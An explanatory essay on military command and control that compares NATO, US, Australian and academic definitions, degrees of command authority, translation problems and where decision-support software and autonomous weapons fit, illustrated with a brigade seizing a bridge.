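# Military Command and Control: How Doctrine Defines It and What "Control" Requires

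## Military doctrine, commanders and staffs

Command and control (C2) is the way military commanders direct their forces and make sure their orders take effect. It covers the commander's authority, the headquarters that supports the commander, and the radios, networks and software that carry decisions to units and information back from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the subject into five questions (who, what, when, where and how). Congress has mostly been concerned with two of them, who commands the forces and with what equipment.

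Doctrine is the official guidance armed forces write on how they operate, including how command and control (C2) should work. The most widely shared definitions come from NATO, whose members agree on a common text and often write their own as well.

### What doctrine is and who approves it

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), which sets the alliance's rules for writing doctrine, defines it as the basic principles that armed forces follow when they act to achieve their objectives. The definition adds that doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgement in application". A policy, by contrast, is a directive that states what forces must and must not do, assigns tasks and often sets political aims. Doctrine covers how to do the work and, as the Joint Warfare Centre's *The JWC Doctrine Development Process* explains, does not address the "what" or the "why". For example, a doctrine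 publication explains how a headquarters plans a river crossing, what to call the relationships between the units involved, and who normally does which job, but it does not order the crossing.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), numbered AJP-01, is at the top of a hierarchy of publications, and all the others derive from it ("joint" means that more than one armed service takes part). The volumes directly below AJP-01 cover broad subjects such as intelligence, planning and the conduct of operations, and those at the next level cover narrower ones such as land operations. The lowest level contains the tactics and procedures that units drill.

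Approval of NATO doctrine is slow and depends on governments as much as on soldiers. A custodian, the nation or NATO body in charge of a publication, gathers a writing team and has up to 180 days to produce a first full draft. Member states and NATO headquarters then have 90 days to comment. After further drafts and a check against other publications, a board under the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, must agree by consensus, which for NATO means that nobody declares opposition. The member states then vote, with 120 days to answer on a revised text and 180 on a new one. Publications at the top of the hierarchy used to need approval from every member except Iceland, but in 2019 the Military Committee lowered the threshold to 75 per cent. A revision takes about two years in total, much longer than software takes to change, and publications are reviewed on a five-year cycle.

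A definition approved through this process is a compromise among governments and is best read as one. Where the wording is loose, that may be why the governments could agree to it.

### How far doctrine binds

"Authoritative but requires judgement" is open to interpretation, and different forces have interpreted it differently. According to NDU Press (2021), the US Congress gave overall responsibility for joint doctrine to one officer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In January 2012, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction stating that joint doctrine is guidance that "will be followed" unless the commander of the joint force judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. NDU Press later put it more mildly, calling joint doctrine official advice that a commander should follow unless he or she determines otherwise. Both wordings let the commander decide when to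 depart from doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have since replaced the 2012 instruction several times, most recently in November 2025.

Legal trouble arising from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan brought professional guidance under closer scrutiny, and the UK concluded that its forces sometimes need explicit instructions on what they must and must not do. It puts these instructions in joint tactics, techniques and procedures, a separate class of document that troops must follow. British joint doctrine notes, by contrast, present ideas on new subjects and carry no endorsement, so a bold statement in one about some new technology does not establish the settled position of the UK armed forces.

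Doctrine therefore cannot replace law. A doctrinal definition of control can set out what a competent commander is supposed to be able to do, and a court or an inquiry can measure conduct against that standard. But the definition cannot forbid a weapon. Governments forbid weapons through treaties, national law and policy, and they limit the use of force in a given operation through rules of engagement, which are directives on when, how and to what degree troops may use force.

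### National doctrine inside alliance doctrine

NATO's own headquarters use NATO doctrine and may not apply a national version, but member states have more freedom. The Canadian Forces, for example, adopted NATO's definition of doctrine word for word in their guide to writing doctrine. The UK adopts whole NATO publications as its national doctrine wherever it can, and writes its own only where no NATO text exists or the NATO text does not meet British needs.

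Where the UK only partly agrees with a NATO publication, it adds its own text in boxes marked with a UK flag. The NATO text is unchanged, but where terms or processes differ, the box takes precedence for British forces. For instance, *Allied Joint Doctrine* lists cyberspace as the last of NATO's five operational domains, while a flagged box on the next page names the last domain as "cyber and electromagnetic". The same edition can therefore circulate in two forms. NATO issued Edition D of its volume on the conduct of operations in August 2025, and the UK government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* (2017) records a version with British additions in January 2026. Anyone who cites "NATO's definition" from a British copy could easily quote a UK addition by mistake.

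States that disagree outright can record a reservation, a note at the front of the publication listing the parts they do not intend to implement. Many of these disagreements are about vocabulary. Germany told NATO, in response to an older edition of the land operations volume, that it would not use terms such as "joint objectives" because neither NATO's terminology nor German doctrine contained them. The United States and the UK objected to terms in an earlier edition of *AJP-3.3*, NATO's volume on air and space operations. Vocabulary matters because an officer reading an order from another country has to rely on its wording alone.

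### An order and a report

A brigade is a formation of several thousand soldiers. It contains battalions of several hundred soldiers each, and each battalion contains companies of a hundred or so. Each of these levels is called an echelon. The commander at each echelon is the subordinate of the one above and the superior of those below, and this line of commanders is called the chain of command.

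The brigade commander decides to use a road bridge and orders one battalion to secure it. Her staff, the officers who gather information, prepare plans and follow events on her behalf, draft the order for her approval. The battalion commander then makes his own plan and assigns the bridge to one of his companies. A NATO mission should have five parts (who, what, when, where and why), so his order is roughly that B Company is to seize the road bridge by four in the morning so that the brigade's trucks can cross at dawn. The company commander decides how to do it, and the battalion commander has also lent her the use of his mortars for an hour. He has delegated, which means he has passed authority down the chain but still has to answer for the result.

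At half past three she reports that she holds the bridge, but one span is damaged and the bridge can carry only light vehicles, not loaded trucks. An officer on the battalion staff compares the report with the order and sees that the company has done its task but the purpose has still failed. The battalion commander has no authority over the brigade's trucks, so he sends the report up to brigade. The brigade staff work out two options, a repair by engineers and a ford upstream. The brigade commander chooses the ford and issues a new order.

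Throughout this, the staff compared, warned and proposed, and may well have signed orders in the commander's name, but none of this gave them command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) assigns the staff much of the daily work of control within the commander's guidelines, and calls for them to give short, timely direction rather than long, elaborate orders.

Now suppose armed men start digging in on the far bank, and the rules of engagement do not let the company fire on them unless they attack. The company commander may request a change, with reasons, through the chain of command, as NATO allows commanders at any level to do. Neither her battalion commander nor the brigade commander can grant it, because only the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, can authorise a change to NATO's rules of engagement. In the meantime, she keeps the right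 to defend her soldiers.

If the company comes from a different country than the brigade, the brigade commander may have less control of her force than she thinks. Every force in a multinational operation has two chains of command, one through the alliance or coalition and one to its own government. That government may impose caveats, which are restrictions on what its troops may do, and NATO expects commanders at every level to know them. A brigade commander who doesn't know them might order the company forward at night and only then learn that its government forbids this.

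### Where machines enter

Machines can enter this story in two quite different places.

The brigade headquarters might run software that combines drone video with reports from the companies, marks some vehicles on the far bank as probable enemy guns, and ranks the brigade's weapons by how likely each is to hit those vehicles. Such software is a decision-support system, meaning that it gathers information or proposes plans or targets, and a human decides. It does work that staff officers used to do. In November 2022, the Congressional Research Service described a very large version, a US concept called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It would link the sensors of all the services into one network, use artificial intelligence to identify targets in the data, and recommend the best weapon for each. Defence officials compared it to Uber, whose software matches passengers with drivers.

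The other place is at the bridge, where the company might launch a small armed drone that circles over the far bank, picks out a vehicle by itself and dives on it. This drone is an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It takes roughly the place of a subordinate at the end of the chain of command, where orders are carried out.

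The difference between a list of proposed targets and a drone is what would happen if everyone in the headquarters stopped work for ten minutes. The list would stay on the screen and nobody would be hurt because of it, but the drone would carry on and strike.

The distinction depends on how software is used. The same target-recognition program can feed a screen or steer a warhead, and changing its settings to remove human approval would turn the first use into the second. Demand for faster decisions puts pressure on that approval step. US defence officials argued that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process takes days. The Congressional Research Service reported that sceptics asked how much a human would be needed for decisions at that speed, and whether reducing the human role was appropriate at all. An officer who has two seconds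 to consider each proposed target still formally makes the decision. There is reason to doubt how much that formal role is worth, and its value depends on what deciding involves, which the software's label does not settle.

### Why the wording matters

The definition of a term like "control" determines who may give an order, who must check that it is carried out, and who is accountable for the outcome. Suppose a brigade lends B Company a platoon of engineers. One phrase in the order determines whether the company commander may only have them work on a damaged bridge or may also send them to clear mines down the road. If she sends them to clear mines and they are killed, an inquiry will begin by examining that phrase.

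Governments also dispute such phrases when far more is at stake. Under NATO's current air and space doctrine, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe directly tasks dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, in nuclear operations. France has entered a reservation and will not implement the provision.

Several of the things a commander needs to control a force were in place at the bridge without anyone having to spell them out. The brigade commander had the authority to give the order, and the people who received it understood its purpose. News of the damaged span reached her in time, and she had a way to change course. The company commander could notice that something was wrong and report it or ask for different rules, and she could be tried if she broke the existing ones.

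The same may not hold when the force is a machine. An armed drone over the far bank may have no radio link, and nobody can put it on trial. Engineering might replace some of what a human soldier supplied, and limits that people set before launch might replace more, but some of it may have no replacement. Working out which parts can be replaced, and how, requires a closer look at the definitions than soldiers at a bridge need.

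## Official definitions of command and control

Allied armed forces disagree on what kind of thing "command and control" is. US joint doctrine defines it as something a commander does, NATO as a mixture of authority, responsibility and activity, and Australia as a system.

The table below compares four official definitions. The American one comes from JP 1, the senior publication in US joint doctrine, and the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) adopts it. NATO's current definition comes from Edition D of AJP-3, its volume on the conduct of operations. NATO's 1988 definition was worded differently, and *Modelling Command and Control* (2008), by Stanton, Baber and Harris, still used it. The Australian definition comes from the Australian Defence Force's *Command and Control* (ADDP 00.1, 2009).

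| Document and date | Who holds it | Over whom or what | For what purpose | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US joint doctrine (JP 1), as the U.S. Army adopted it in July 2019 | "a properly designated commander" | "assigned and attached forces" | accomplishing the mission | an activity: the exercise of authority and direction |
| NATO, AJP-3 Edition D, August 2025 | "military commanders" | "military forces" | none stated beyond carrying out operations | authority, responsibilities and activities together |
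| NATO, 1988 | a properly designated individual | assigned resources | a common goal | an activity: the exercise of authority and direction |
| Australia, ADDP 00.1, 2009 | designated personnel | assigned forces | missions and tasks | a system that empowers people to exercise lawful authority and direction |

NATO's 1988 wording is nearly the same as the American sentence, but with civilian nouns in place of military ones. A fire chief or a port manager would meet that definition, whereas the 2025 wording is plainly about soldiers.

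### Who holds it, and over whom

The American and Australian definitions both require that somebody has designated the people in charge. Suppose the most experienced officer at the brigade's bridge is a major visiting from another unit. Everyone may listen to her, but she does not have command and control of the company, because nobody appointed her. NATO's definition omits designation, but three paragraphs later the text describes a commander as the individual whom the alliance has mandated to achieve a mission. Australia's phrase "designated personnel" is looser, since it might include a duty officer in an operations room who commands nobody. The Australian definition also requires the authority to be lawful. The American definition of command and control does not mention lawfulness, although the separate US definition of command does.

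"Assigned" forces belong to a commander more or less permanently, and "attached" forces join her temporarily. A surveillance drone that the air force sends to help the brigade is normally neither, so under the American wording the brigade commander has no command and control of it, even if she relies heavily on its pictures.

NATO's phrase "military forces" contains no such limit. Later in the same chapter, NATO explains that each nation sets its own conditions on the authority it hands over, such as function, time and location, and always keeps full command of its troops. The definition alone therefore suggests that a NATO commander has more authority over those troops than she does.

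The other large difference is that NATO's definition includes the implementation of orders. This could mean that commanders have authority and duties in seeing that orders take effect, or that carrying out an order is itself part of command and control, so that a private digging a trench under orders is also taking part in it. NATO's separate definition of control supports the first reading because it includes responsibility for implementing orders.

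On that reading, the battalion's staff officer was plainly helping his commander with command and control when he noticed that the damaged bridge would stop the trucks. The American definition covers what he did only if "direction" includes finding out what happened afterwards. The U.S. Army evidently thinks it does, because it also describes command and control as running in several directions, with feedback from lower, higher and neighbouring units.

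Of the four definitions, only NATO's includes responsibility. American doctrine covers it under command, and the U.S. Army holds commanders solely responsible for what their subordinates do. NATO and American doctrine therefore probably agree in substance. But a lawyer or engineer who copies only the American definition of command and control into a requirements document will leave out the commander's responsibility.

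### Authority, activity or system

The last column of the table matters most when something breaks. If the enemy jams every radio in a brigade for an hour, the brigade commander keeps her authority, since B Company's orders still bind it and no one else has gained the right to change them. But she can barely exercise that authority, and the system is down. An officer who reports "we have lost command and control" is right under the Australian definition and mostly right under the American one. Under NATO's definition, the activities have stopped, but the authority and responsibilities remain.

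The U.S. Army handles this by keeping three terms apart:

- Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction.
- The command and control *system* is made up of the command posts, networks, people and processes that a commander organises to run operations.
- The command and control *warfighting function* is that system plus the tasks that go with it. A warfighting function is the Army's name for a group of tasks and systems with a common purpose.

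The Army considers people the most important part of the system and holds that technology cannot support command and control without trained personnel. Under this scheme, a new radio network improves the system but does not change who may give orders.

In practice the three terms overlap. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* explains that the revised edition of FM 6-0, the field manual for commanders and staffs, has chapters on the four parts of the system. In May 2026 the Army was promoting a doctrine note on how to break up large headquarters, which surveillance and long-range weapons have made easy targets. Under the note, according to DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), units are to spread the work over a network of smaller "C2 nodes" and manage eight factors, including mobility, dispersion and the signals that a node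 gives off. A node in this sense is a physical target made up of people, vehicles and antennas.

The Army's current modernisation effort is called Next Generation Command and Control. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026), a podcast with two of the effort's architects, describes command and control as how the Army makes decisions, passes on orders, coordinates its units and keeps an operation headed for "a common goal". This describes the activity well and plainly, but it mentions neither a commander nor authority. The phrase "common goal" happens to match NATO's 1988 wording.

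NATO also uses the term inconsistently. It defines command and control as an authority, but within two pages it also calls it a joint function, says planners should tailor its structure to the circumstances, and says it should be agile. These descriptions are not exactly wrong, but the meaning has shifted, since an authority cannot be agile.

The emphasis has drifted toward the system because governments can buy a network but not authority, so most of the money and public discussion go to the system. The Australian definition at least starts with the system and keeps lawful authority in the same sentence. Its weakness is that a hurried reader may remember "system" and forget the rest.

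### French, German and Russian

English splits the subject into two words, and other languages put the boundary somewhere else or have none.

In French, *contrôle* tends to mean checking, even though *commandement et contrôle* matches the English word for word. The word comes from *contre-rôle*, a duplicate register that clerks kept to verify the first. A *contrôle* at school is a test. In *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916), the French mining engineer Henri Fayol listed commanding and controlling as separate tasks of management. For him, controlling meant making sure that everything happens according to the rules and the orders given.

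French defence institutions use *contrôle* in the same way. The *Contrôle général des armées* is a body of inspectors and auditors who report to the minister. France's joint operations centre, which runs operations as they happen, is a centre for *planification* and *conduite*. A French officer who reads *contrôle* in an alliance text therefore has to remember that it includes steering, which is already part of the ordinary meaning of *conduite*.

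German uses one word, *Führung*, for leadership, command and the running of an operation, where English has at least three. A translator could fairly render *Truppenführung*, the title of the German army's 1933 field manual, as the leadership of troops or the command of troops. German also has *Kontrolle*, but in the German army's description of how a commander works, *Kontrolle* is a step within *Führung* in which the commander checks whether the troops have done what the order required. *Führung* is an accurate enough translation of "command and control", but it is harder to translate back because the German text does not show whether the author meant command or control.

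The Russian term *upravlenie* is broader still. It covers steering a machine, administering a state and directing troops, and Soviet writers on cybernetics used it for control in the engineering sense. The Russian Ministry of Defence's military encyclopaedia defines *upravlenie voyskami* (*upravlenie* of troops) as the purposeful activity of commanders, staffs and other directing bodies in keeping forces ready, preparing operations and leading forces as they carry out their tasks.

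Unlike the four definitions in the table, this one includes staffs as actors alongside the commander and covers keeping units ready in peacetime. English translators haven't always used the same term for *upravlenie*. When the US Air Force published a 1977 Soviet textbook by Ivanov, Savel'yev and Shemanskiy, it translated the word as "command and control" in the title. Other translators write "troop control", which makes the same activity sound much narrower.

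The Russian word *kontrol'* also means checking or verification. This affects United Nations negotiators, who work in six languages, including French and Russian. When they discuss "human control" over weapons, the Russian text has *kontrol'*, where an engineer would expect *upravlenie*. Delegates can therefore agree on a sentence while one pictures a person steering the weapon and another pictures a person inspecting what it does.

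### The US Army drops the term and restores it

The Army once replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command," the approach in which subordinates learn what to achieve and why, and decide for themselves how. Its 2003 manual on the subject was titled *Mission Command: Command and Control of Army Forces*. When the Army made the change in May 2012, it issued a new manual titled just *Mission Command*.

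By then, "mission command" could mean the philosophy, the warfighting function or the information technology that supported it, as Stenson and Crisco (2019) recount in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. A complaint about a brigade's poor mission command could therefore be about a colonel who micromanaged or servers that kept crashing.

The U.S. Army later acknowledged that the new term often meant the same thing in practice as the one it had replaced. Different generations of leaders expected different things from it, both on operations and in barracks. The Army also found that applying the label to several things had unintentionally eroded the importance of the idea it was supposed to promote.

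The 2019 manual restored the term "command and control" and the full 2003 title. The U.S. Army adopted the joint definition of command and control, wrote new definitions of mission command and of the command and control system, and rescinded the terms "mission command system" and "mission command warfighting function". It also stopped defining "art of command" and "science of control". The editors overlooked at least one use of "mission command warfighting function", in a paragraph on the renamed function.

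The Army made the change partly for clarity and partly because it was turning towards large-scale combat, in which it expects to fight beside other services and countries. Stenson and Crisco add that the revision matched the terminology of the Army's network modernisation strategy. Colonel Rich Creed, who directed the Army's doctrine writers, told them that soldiers and senior leaders had asked for more emphasis on what was distinctive about the Army's approach. The Army kept mission command as that approach, so the revision changed its terminology but did not, at least officially, reduce its trust in subordinates.

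The U.S. Army wrote that its joint and multinational partners all use the term "command and control". They do in English, but the table shows that they don't share a definition, which weakens the argument. German and Russian officers use a different word in their own languages. The 2019 manual implements a NATO standardisation agreement on the command and control of allied land forces, but defines the phrase in American terms. A shared term is still better than having Americans say "mission command" while their allies say "command and control", but an American officer under a NATO commander would be wise to check what the commander means by it.

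### Which editions are in force

Edition D of NATO's AJP-3 took effect on 6 August 2025, replacing Edition C. NATO told its members to destroy their copies of the old edition.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have split JP 1 into two volumes, and since 2020 the American definition has been in the second, *The Joint Force*, with its wording unchanged. The Army's 2019 citation of plain "JP 1" is therefore out of date, but the definition it supports is still current. The Army does not appear to have replaced ADP 6-0, and its more recent publications use the restored vocabulary.

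The newest of these is the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), signed by the Vice Chief of Staff, General Christopher LaNeve, and released on 7 October 2026. It is "operational warfighting guidance" and, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), builds on existing doctrine for operations across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. In the foreword, LaNeve asks the Army to reinforce the new approach in how it trains, educates and develops doctrine, so changes to the manuals would come later and the 2019 definition stands for now.

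The guidance uses "command and control" mostly for equipment and connections. The U.S. Army counts a modernised command-and-control network, with mobile satellite and ground links, among its recent achievements. It wants units to receive robots, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence in large numbers, with command and control "that keep pace". Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) quotes a list of near-term priorities that includes "an enduring command-and-control architecture" alongside fuel tanks and munitions stores.

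The same holds for the enemy. In one example that Military Times reproduces, a commander strikes an opposing command post while electronic warfare units jam its backup communications. The attack removes the system and perhaps the enemy commander, but the next officer in line still has the authority to take over.

The Army wants artificial intelligence to process sensor data and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, The Vanguard USA reports. But according to the general's guidance, quoted by Military Times, uncrewed systems and autonomous networks "can never replace the human judgment" of soldiers. That statement expresses a belief and does not set a rule about which decisions a person must make. The definition in force is stricter on this point because it requires a designated commander.

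### A definition without a commander

Academics have proposed a definition that does not require a commander. *C2 Re-envisioned* (2015), by Vassiliou, Alberts and Agre, defines command and control as a "set of organizational and technical attributes and processes" by which an enterprise uses human, physical and information resources to solve problems and accomplish missions. The definition also leaves out authority, orders and subordinates. An "enterprise" can be an army, a company or a loose collection of agencies.

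Such a definition is useful for describing how well groups work together when nobody commands them all. After an earthquake, for example, soldiers, ministries, charities and foreign rescue teams work on the same problem without a common commander, but somebody still has to find out which roads are open and who has spare trucks. NATO acknowledges that a commander working with civilian partners may achieve no more than coordination and keeping out of each other's way, and may have to negotiate her intent with them. Alberts had gone further in *Agility, Focus, and Convergence* (2007), arguing that the phrase "command and control" was holding back thought and proposing "focus and convergence" instead.

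Suppose the engineers at the bridge want to repair the span and the brigade staff prefer the ford. Both groups are using resources to solve a problem, and both may have excellent processes. The academic definition describes this disagreement well but does not establish whose choice counts. Under the American definition, the brigade commander decides because she is the designated commander.

The definition also does not distinguish lawful forces from unlawful ones. Mutinous battalions that seize a capital efficiently and hackers who take over a fleet of drones and fly it well both meet it. That may be useful to a researcher who wants to know why the coup succeeded, but a court would need to know who had the right to give the orders, and would have to consult one of the official texts to find out.

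Command and control is also tested when a unit loses its leader. The U.S. Army tells the story of Corporal Alvin York, whose platoon attacked German machine guns in the Argonne forest in 1918. The platoon's lieutenant died early, and a sergeant took command and sent another sergeant with a small party behind the guns. A burst of fire killed six of that party and wounded three. York, the highest-ranking man not hit, took charge of the remaining seven, and by the end of the day they had brought in 132 prisoners.

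The academic definition can be used to describe how the party lost more than half its people and the rest solved the problem brilliantly. But York didn't have to wait for the group to work out a process. Because of rank, the survivors knew whose orders to follow, and York knew that the decision was now his.

A commander-centred definition can also give one person credit for what was achieved by a headquarters, a network and a good deal of luck. Vassiliou, Alberts and Agre are right that much of what makes a force effective lies outside the commander. Their definition is useful for comparing how organisations perform, but it is poorly suited to an inquiry. An air-defence battery that detects, ranks and shoots down missiles by itself would fully satisfy it, even if the crew did nothing. If the battery shot down an airliner, investigators using the American definition would at least have to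 look for the designated commander and ask what authority and direction that person had exercised.

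## Command as personal authority and its degrees

Only a person can hold command. The U.S. Army defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment", and adds that only an individual can command, not an organisation or a headquarters. The definition in NATO's *AJP-01* likewise vests command in "a member of the armed forces".

### The four elements

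The U.S. Army divides command into authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership.

A commander's official authority comes from law and regulation, and it lets her enforce orders in a way a civilian manager cannot. Her personal authority comes from the people who follow her, and she earns it through experience, character and example. The US Army illustrates the difference with General Matthew Ridgway. On 23 December 1950 the commander of the US Eighth Army in Korea died in a jeep accident while his army was retreating from a Chinese offensive. Ridgway, then on the Army staff at home, got a telephone call telling him to take over. A brief statement on arrival would give him all the official authority he needed, but he also planned to meet every commander in his battle area face to face before deciding whether to stand or attack.

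A commander is responsible for the mission, for the health, welfare, morale and discipline of the soldiers, and for the use of equipment and supplies. Where these conflict, the Army puts the mission first, then soldiers, then resources. A staff officer of the same rank has a lighter legal and ethical burden.

Decision making means choosing a course of action and changing it as events unfold. It includes judging whether and when to decide, because waiting for better information also has drawbacks. Leadership is how a commander gets people to carry out the decision, through example, persuasion and sometimes compulsion.

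NATO calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves authority, personal responsibility and accountability. The U.S. Army likewise writes that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform". Neither argues at length that command must be human, and it is not obvious which of the four elements of command is supposed to exclude a machine.

### Responsibility that survives delegation

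A commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Suppose the battalion commander at the bridge lets his operations officer direct the mortars for the night, and the officer misreads a map and hits a farmhouse. The officer answers to the battalion commander for how he used the authority. The battalion commander still answers to the brigade commander for the farmhouse, and also for choosing that officer and for the instructions he gave him.

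NATO describes accountability as an obligation to answer for the proper use of delegated authority and resources, and it includes a duty to act. The operations officer would also have to answer if he had left the mortars idle while the company came under attack. In return, his superior must give him enough authority for the task.

In one passage of its 2025 volume on operations, NATO uses the word "responsibility" carelessly. It tells commanders to delegate responsibilities to as low a level as possible, and a few lines later tells them that they always retain responsibility. The first use presumably means duties, and the second means having to answer for the result. An officer who missed the distinction could think he had delegated both.

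A commander cannot delegate more authority than she received, and NATO lets her change the conditions later or take the authority back. She should also name the decisions she keeps. The German manual *Truppenführung*, which the U.S. Army quotes with approval, warned commanders against surrendering decisions for which they alone were responsible.

A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility, which gives her a reason to choose her subordinates carefully and check on them. If responsibility moved down with authority, she could escape blame for a dangerous job by giving it to a lieutenant. This rule concerns responsibility within the chain of command. Criminal law applies a narrower test for convicting a commander of a subordinate's crimes.

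### Command as human will

*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), by the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann, sets out to explain why command should be human. Pigeau and McCann began in 1993, when they were given the job of setting up a research programme on command and control. After a year of reading and interviewing commanders, they concluded that hardly anyone agreed on the terms. They found NATO's definitions circular, since the definition of command used the word "control" and the definition of control relied on ideas from command. NATO's current definition of command still includes the word "control".

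They start by assuming that only humans command. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". Feedback and correction are only one part of control in this sense, which covers nearly everything an army owns or writes down, including weapons, databases, rules of engagement, standard procedures and even the chain of command. People invented all of these and have to change them when they stop fitting the situation.

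Pigeau and McCann treat command as having two parts, creativity and will, and describe will as "diligent purposefulness". Will requires motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what their job descriptions require. Production slows because the rules don't cover all the small problems that workers used to solve willingly. The workers are as creative as before, but they no longer want to use their creativity.

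On this account, commanding means creating procedures, starting and stopping them, and altering them in response to events. Controlling means monitoring procedures, carrying them out, and adjusting them in ways planned beforehand. A platoon commander who relays the company's order unchanged is controlling, even though he is giving an order. A pilot alone in a fighter can command even with nobody to give orders to.

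By Pigeau and McCann's definition, anyone in uniform can command, down to the newest recruit. This conflicts with official doctrine. The U.S. Army treats command as a status that comes with rank or assignment, whereas Pigeau and McCann describe an ability. But their definition explains a drawback of control that the official ones leave out. Every procedure rules out alternatives, and a headquarters that controls too much stifles the initiative it depends on. They cite the historian Martin van Creveld on Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade, and division commanders circling above him in helicopters, each higher than the last.

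Their model of command capability has three dimensions:

- *Competency* is physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skill. They think armed forces train the first two well and neglect the others.
- *Authority* is legal or personal, much as in the U.S. Army's account.
- *Responsibility* is partly a willingness to answer to superiors and followers, and partly a sense of obligation that a person generates for herself. They consider the second part the most fundamental in the whole model.

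Skill, authority and responsibility should rise together over a career. A recruit has little skill and should have little authority or responsibility, while a general should have a lot of all three. Problems arise when authority and responsibility don't match. Someone who accepts great responsibility without enough authority is in what they call ineffectual command. Their example is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda. Someone who has great authority but won't accept responsibility for it is in dangerous command, where abuses happen.

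Pigeau and McCann apply the same framework to automation. An automated system with the power to fire has authority but cannot accept responsibility, so giving it that power creates dangerous command. It also causes the human commander to drift into ineffectual command, because the commander still has to answer for the system but decides less than before.

The paper has no measurements behind the model and no scale on the axes, so the model can sort cases but cannot predict much. Some of the paper's language is also dated. *Redefining Command and Control*, an earlier chapter by the same writers, complained that the allure of technology was sweeping armed forces away, and gave "battlefield digitization" as an example. But the ideas have lasted. NATO now writes that the essence of command lies in "creativity and will", and that a commander earns a second, human kind of authority through personal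 credibility. The wording is so close that NATO very likely took it from the Canadians, directly or at second hand.

### Degrees of authority

A commander rarely has complete authority over everyone she directs. Armed forces therefore divide authority into degrees, and an order that assigns a unit to her also specifies the degree. NATO distinguishes the degrees by whether the holder may plan, reorganise the force, give it missions, delegate authority over it, or coordinate its movement and protection.

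The main distinction is between operational command (OPCOM) and operational control (OPCON). *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships* (Prescott, 2022), an article by an American planner at a NATO centre, states that only a commander with OPCOM may reorganise the force. NATO's 2025 text sets the same rule but allows exceptions by agreement. Under that text, a commander with OPCOM may also use the forces anywhere in her area of operations, whereas OPCON limits their use to the strategic plan that the North Atlantic Council approved.

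The United States has its own terms for degrees of command authority. The encyclopaedia article *Combatant command* lists four. The highest, combatant command (COCOM), belongs to the heads of the large regional and functional commands, who cannot delegate it. The table uses the definitions in NATO's senior doctrine volume and gives the nearest term from US joint doctrine in the last column.

| NATO degree | Reorganise the force | Assign missions | Delegate | Coordinate movement and protection | Nearest US term |
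|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and also administration and discipline | COCOM, but only in part, because the services keep much of the administration |
| Operational command (OPCOM) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the lower degrees | Yes | Operational control (OPCON) |
| Operational control (OPCON) | No, unless the nation agrees | Yes, usually within limits of function, time or place | Yes, tactical command or control | Yes | No exact match: less than US OPCON, more than US TACON |
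| Tactical command (TACOM) | No | Only tasks that serve a mission from higher authority | Yes, tactical control | Yes | None in joint doctrine |
| Tactical control (TACON) | No | No, only detailed direction of tasks already assigned | Not in the definition | Yes, usually locally | Tactical control (TACON) |

"Operational control" (OPCON) is broader in US joint doctrine than in NATO doctrine. In the US definition, it normally includes full authority to organise forces and employ them as the commander thinks necessary, which is close to what NATO calls operational command. If an American colonel in a NATO force receives a Danish battalion under OPCON and sends its companies to three different brigades, she exceeds her authority, even though US doctrine would normally allow it.

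A country always keeps full command of its troops, so it gives a NATO commander only OPCOM or OPCON. This step is called transfer of authority and normally happens when the troops arrive in the area of operations. NATO reserves "transfer" for moving authority from one chain of command to another and "delegate" for passing it down within one, so a government transfers authority to NATO commanders, who then delegate it. NATO's senior volume uses the terms less strictly and describes nations as "delegating" authority to NATO.

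Some arrangements give a commander even less authority. A commander with coordinating authority can make two units consult but cannot make them agree. In a supported and supporting relationship, a common superior tells one commander to help another of equal standing. Prescott insists that this is not a command relationship and that the supported commander has no authority over the supporting one. The 2025 text gives the supported commander slightly more authority, "the general direction of the supporting effort", but the two commanders could disagree about what that covers at a critical moment.

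It is hard to know how well officers cope with these terms. NATO's centre of expertise on command and control, the C2COE, notes that scholars often attack the definitions while practitioners seldom report trouble with them. But when it built an online course on the subject, it suspected that formality, frequent staff changes and exercises that everyone declares successful were hiding difficulties.

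### A drone squadron with a caveat

Suppose a NATO country sends a squadron of twelve armed drones, with their crews and one maintenance section, to an operation that includes the brigade at the bridge. Its government transfers the squadron under OPCON for six months, for surveillance and strikes south of a certain river. It adds the caveat that the drones may strike only people who are attacking friendly troops.

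The transfer goes to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who delegates OPCON to the general in charge of the joint task force. She has the squadron watching a port and now wants it to watch the bridge.

She can change the mission herself, provided the bridge is south of the river and the six months have not run out. She can also give the brigade commander tactical control for the afternoon. The brigade commander may then direct where the drones fly while they watch the bridge, but may not send them to search for supply dumps.

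Next, the general wants to give four drones to a special forces unit forty miles away and leave eight with the brigade. OPCON does not allow this, because she would be employing parts of the unit separately. NATO gives practical reasons for the restriction, including sustainment. The squadron has only one maintenance section, which cannot be in two places. She can ask the sending country to agree to the split. If that country had transferred the squadron under OPCOM, and the supreme commander had passed that degree of authority down to her, she might already have had the power to do it.

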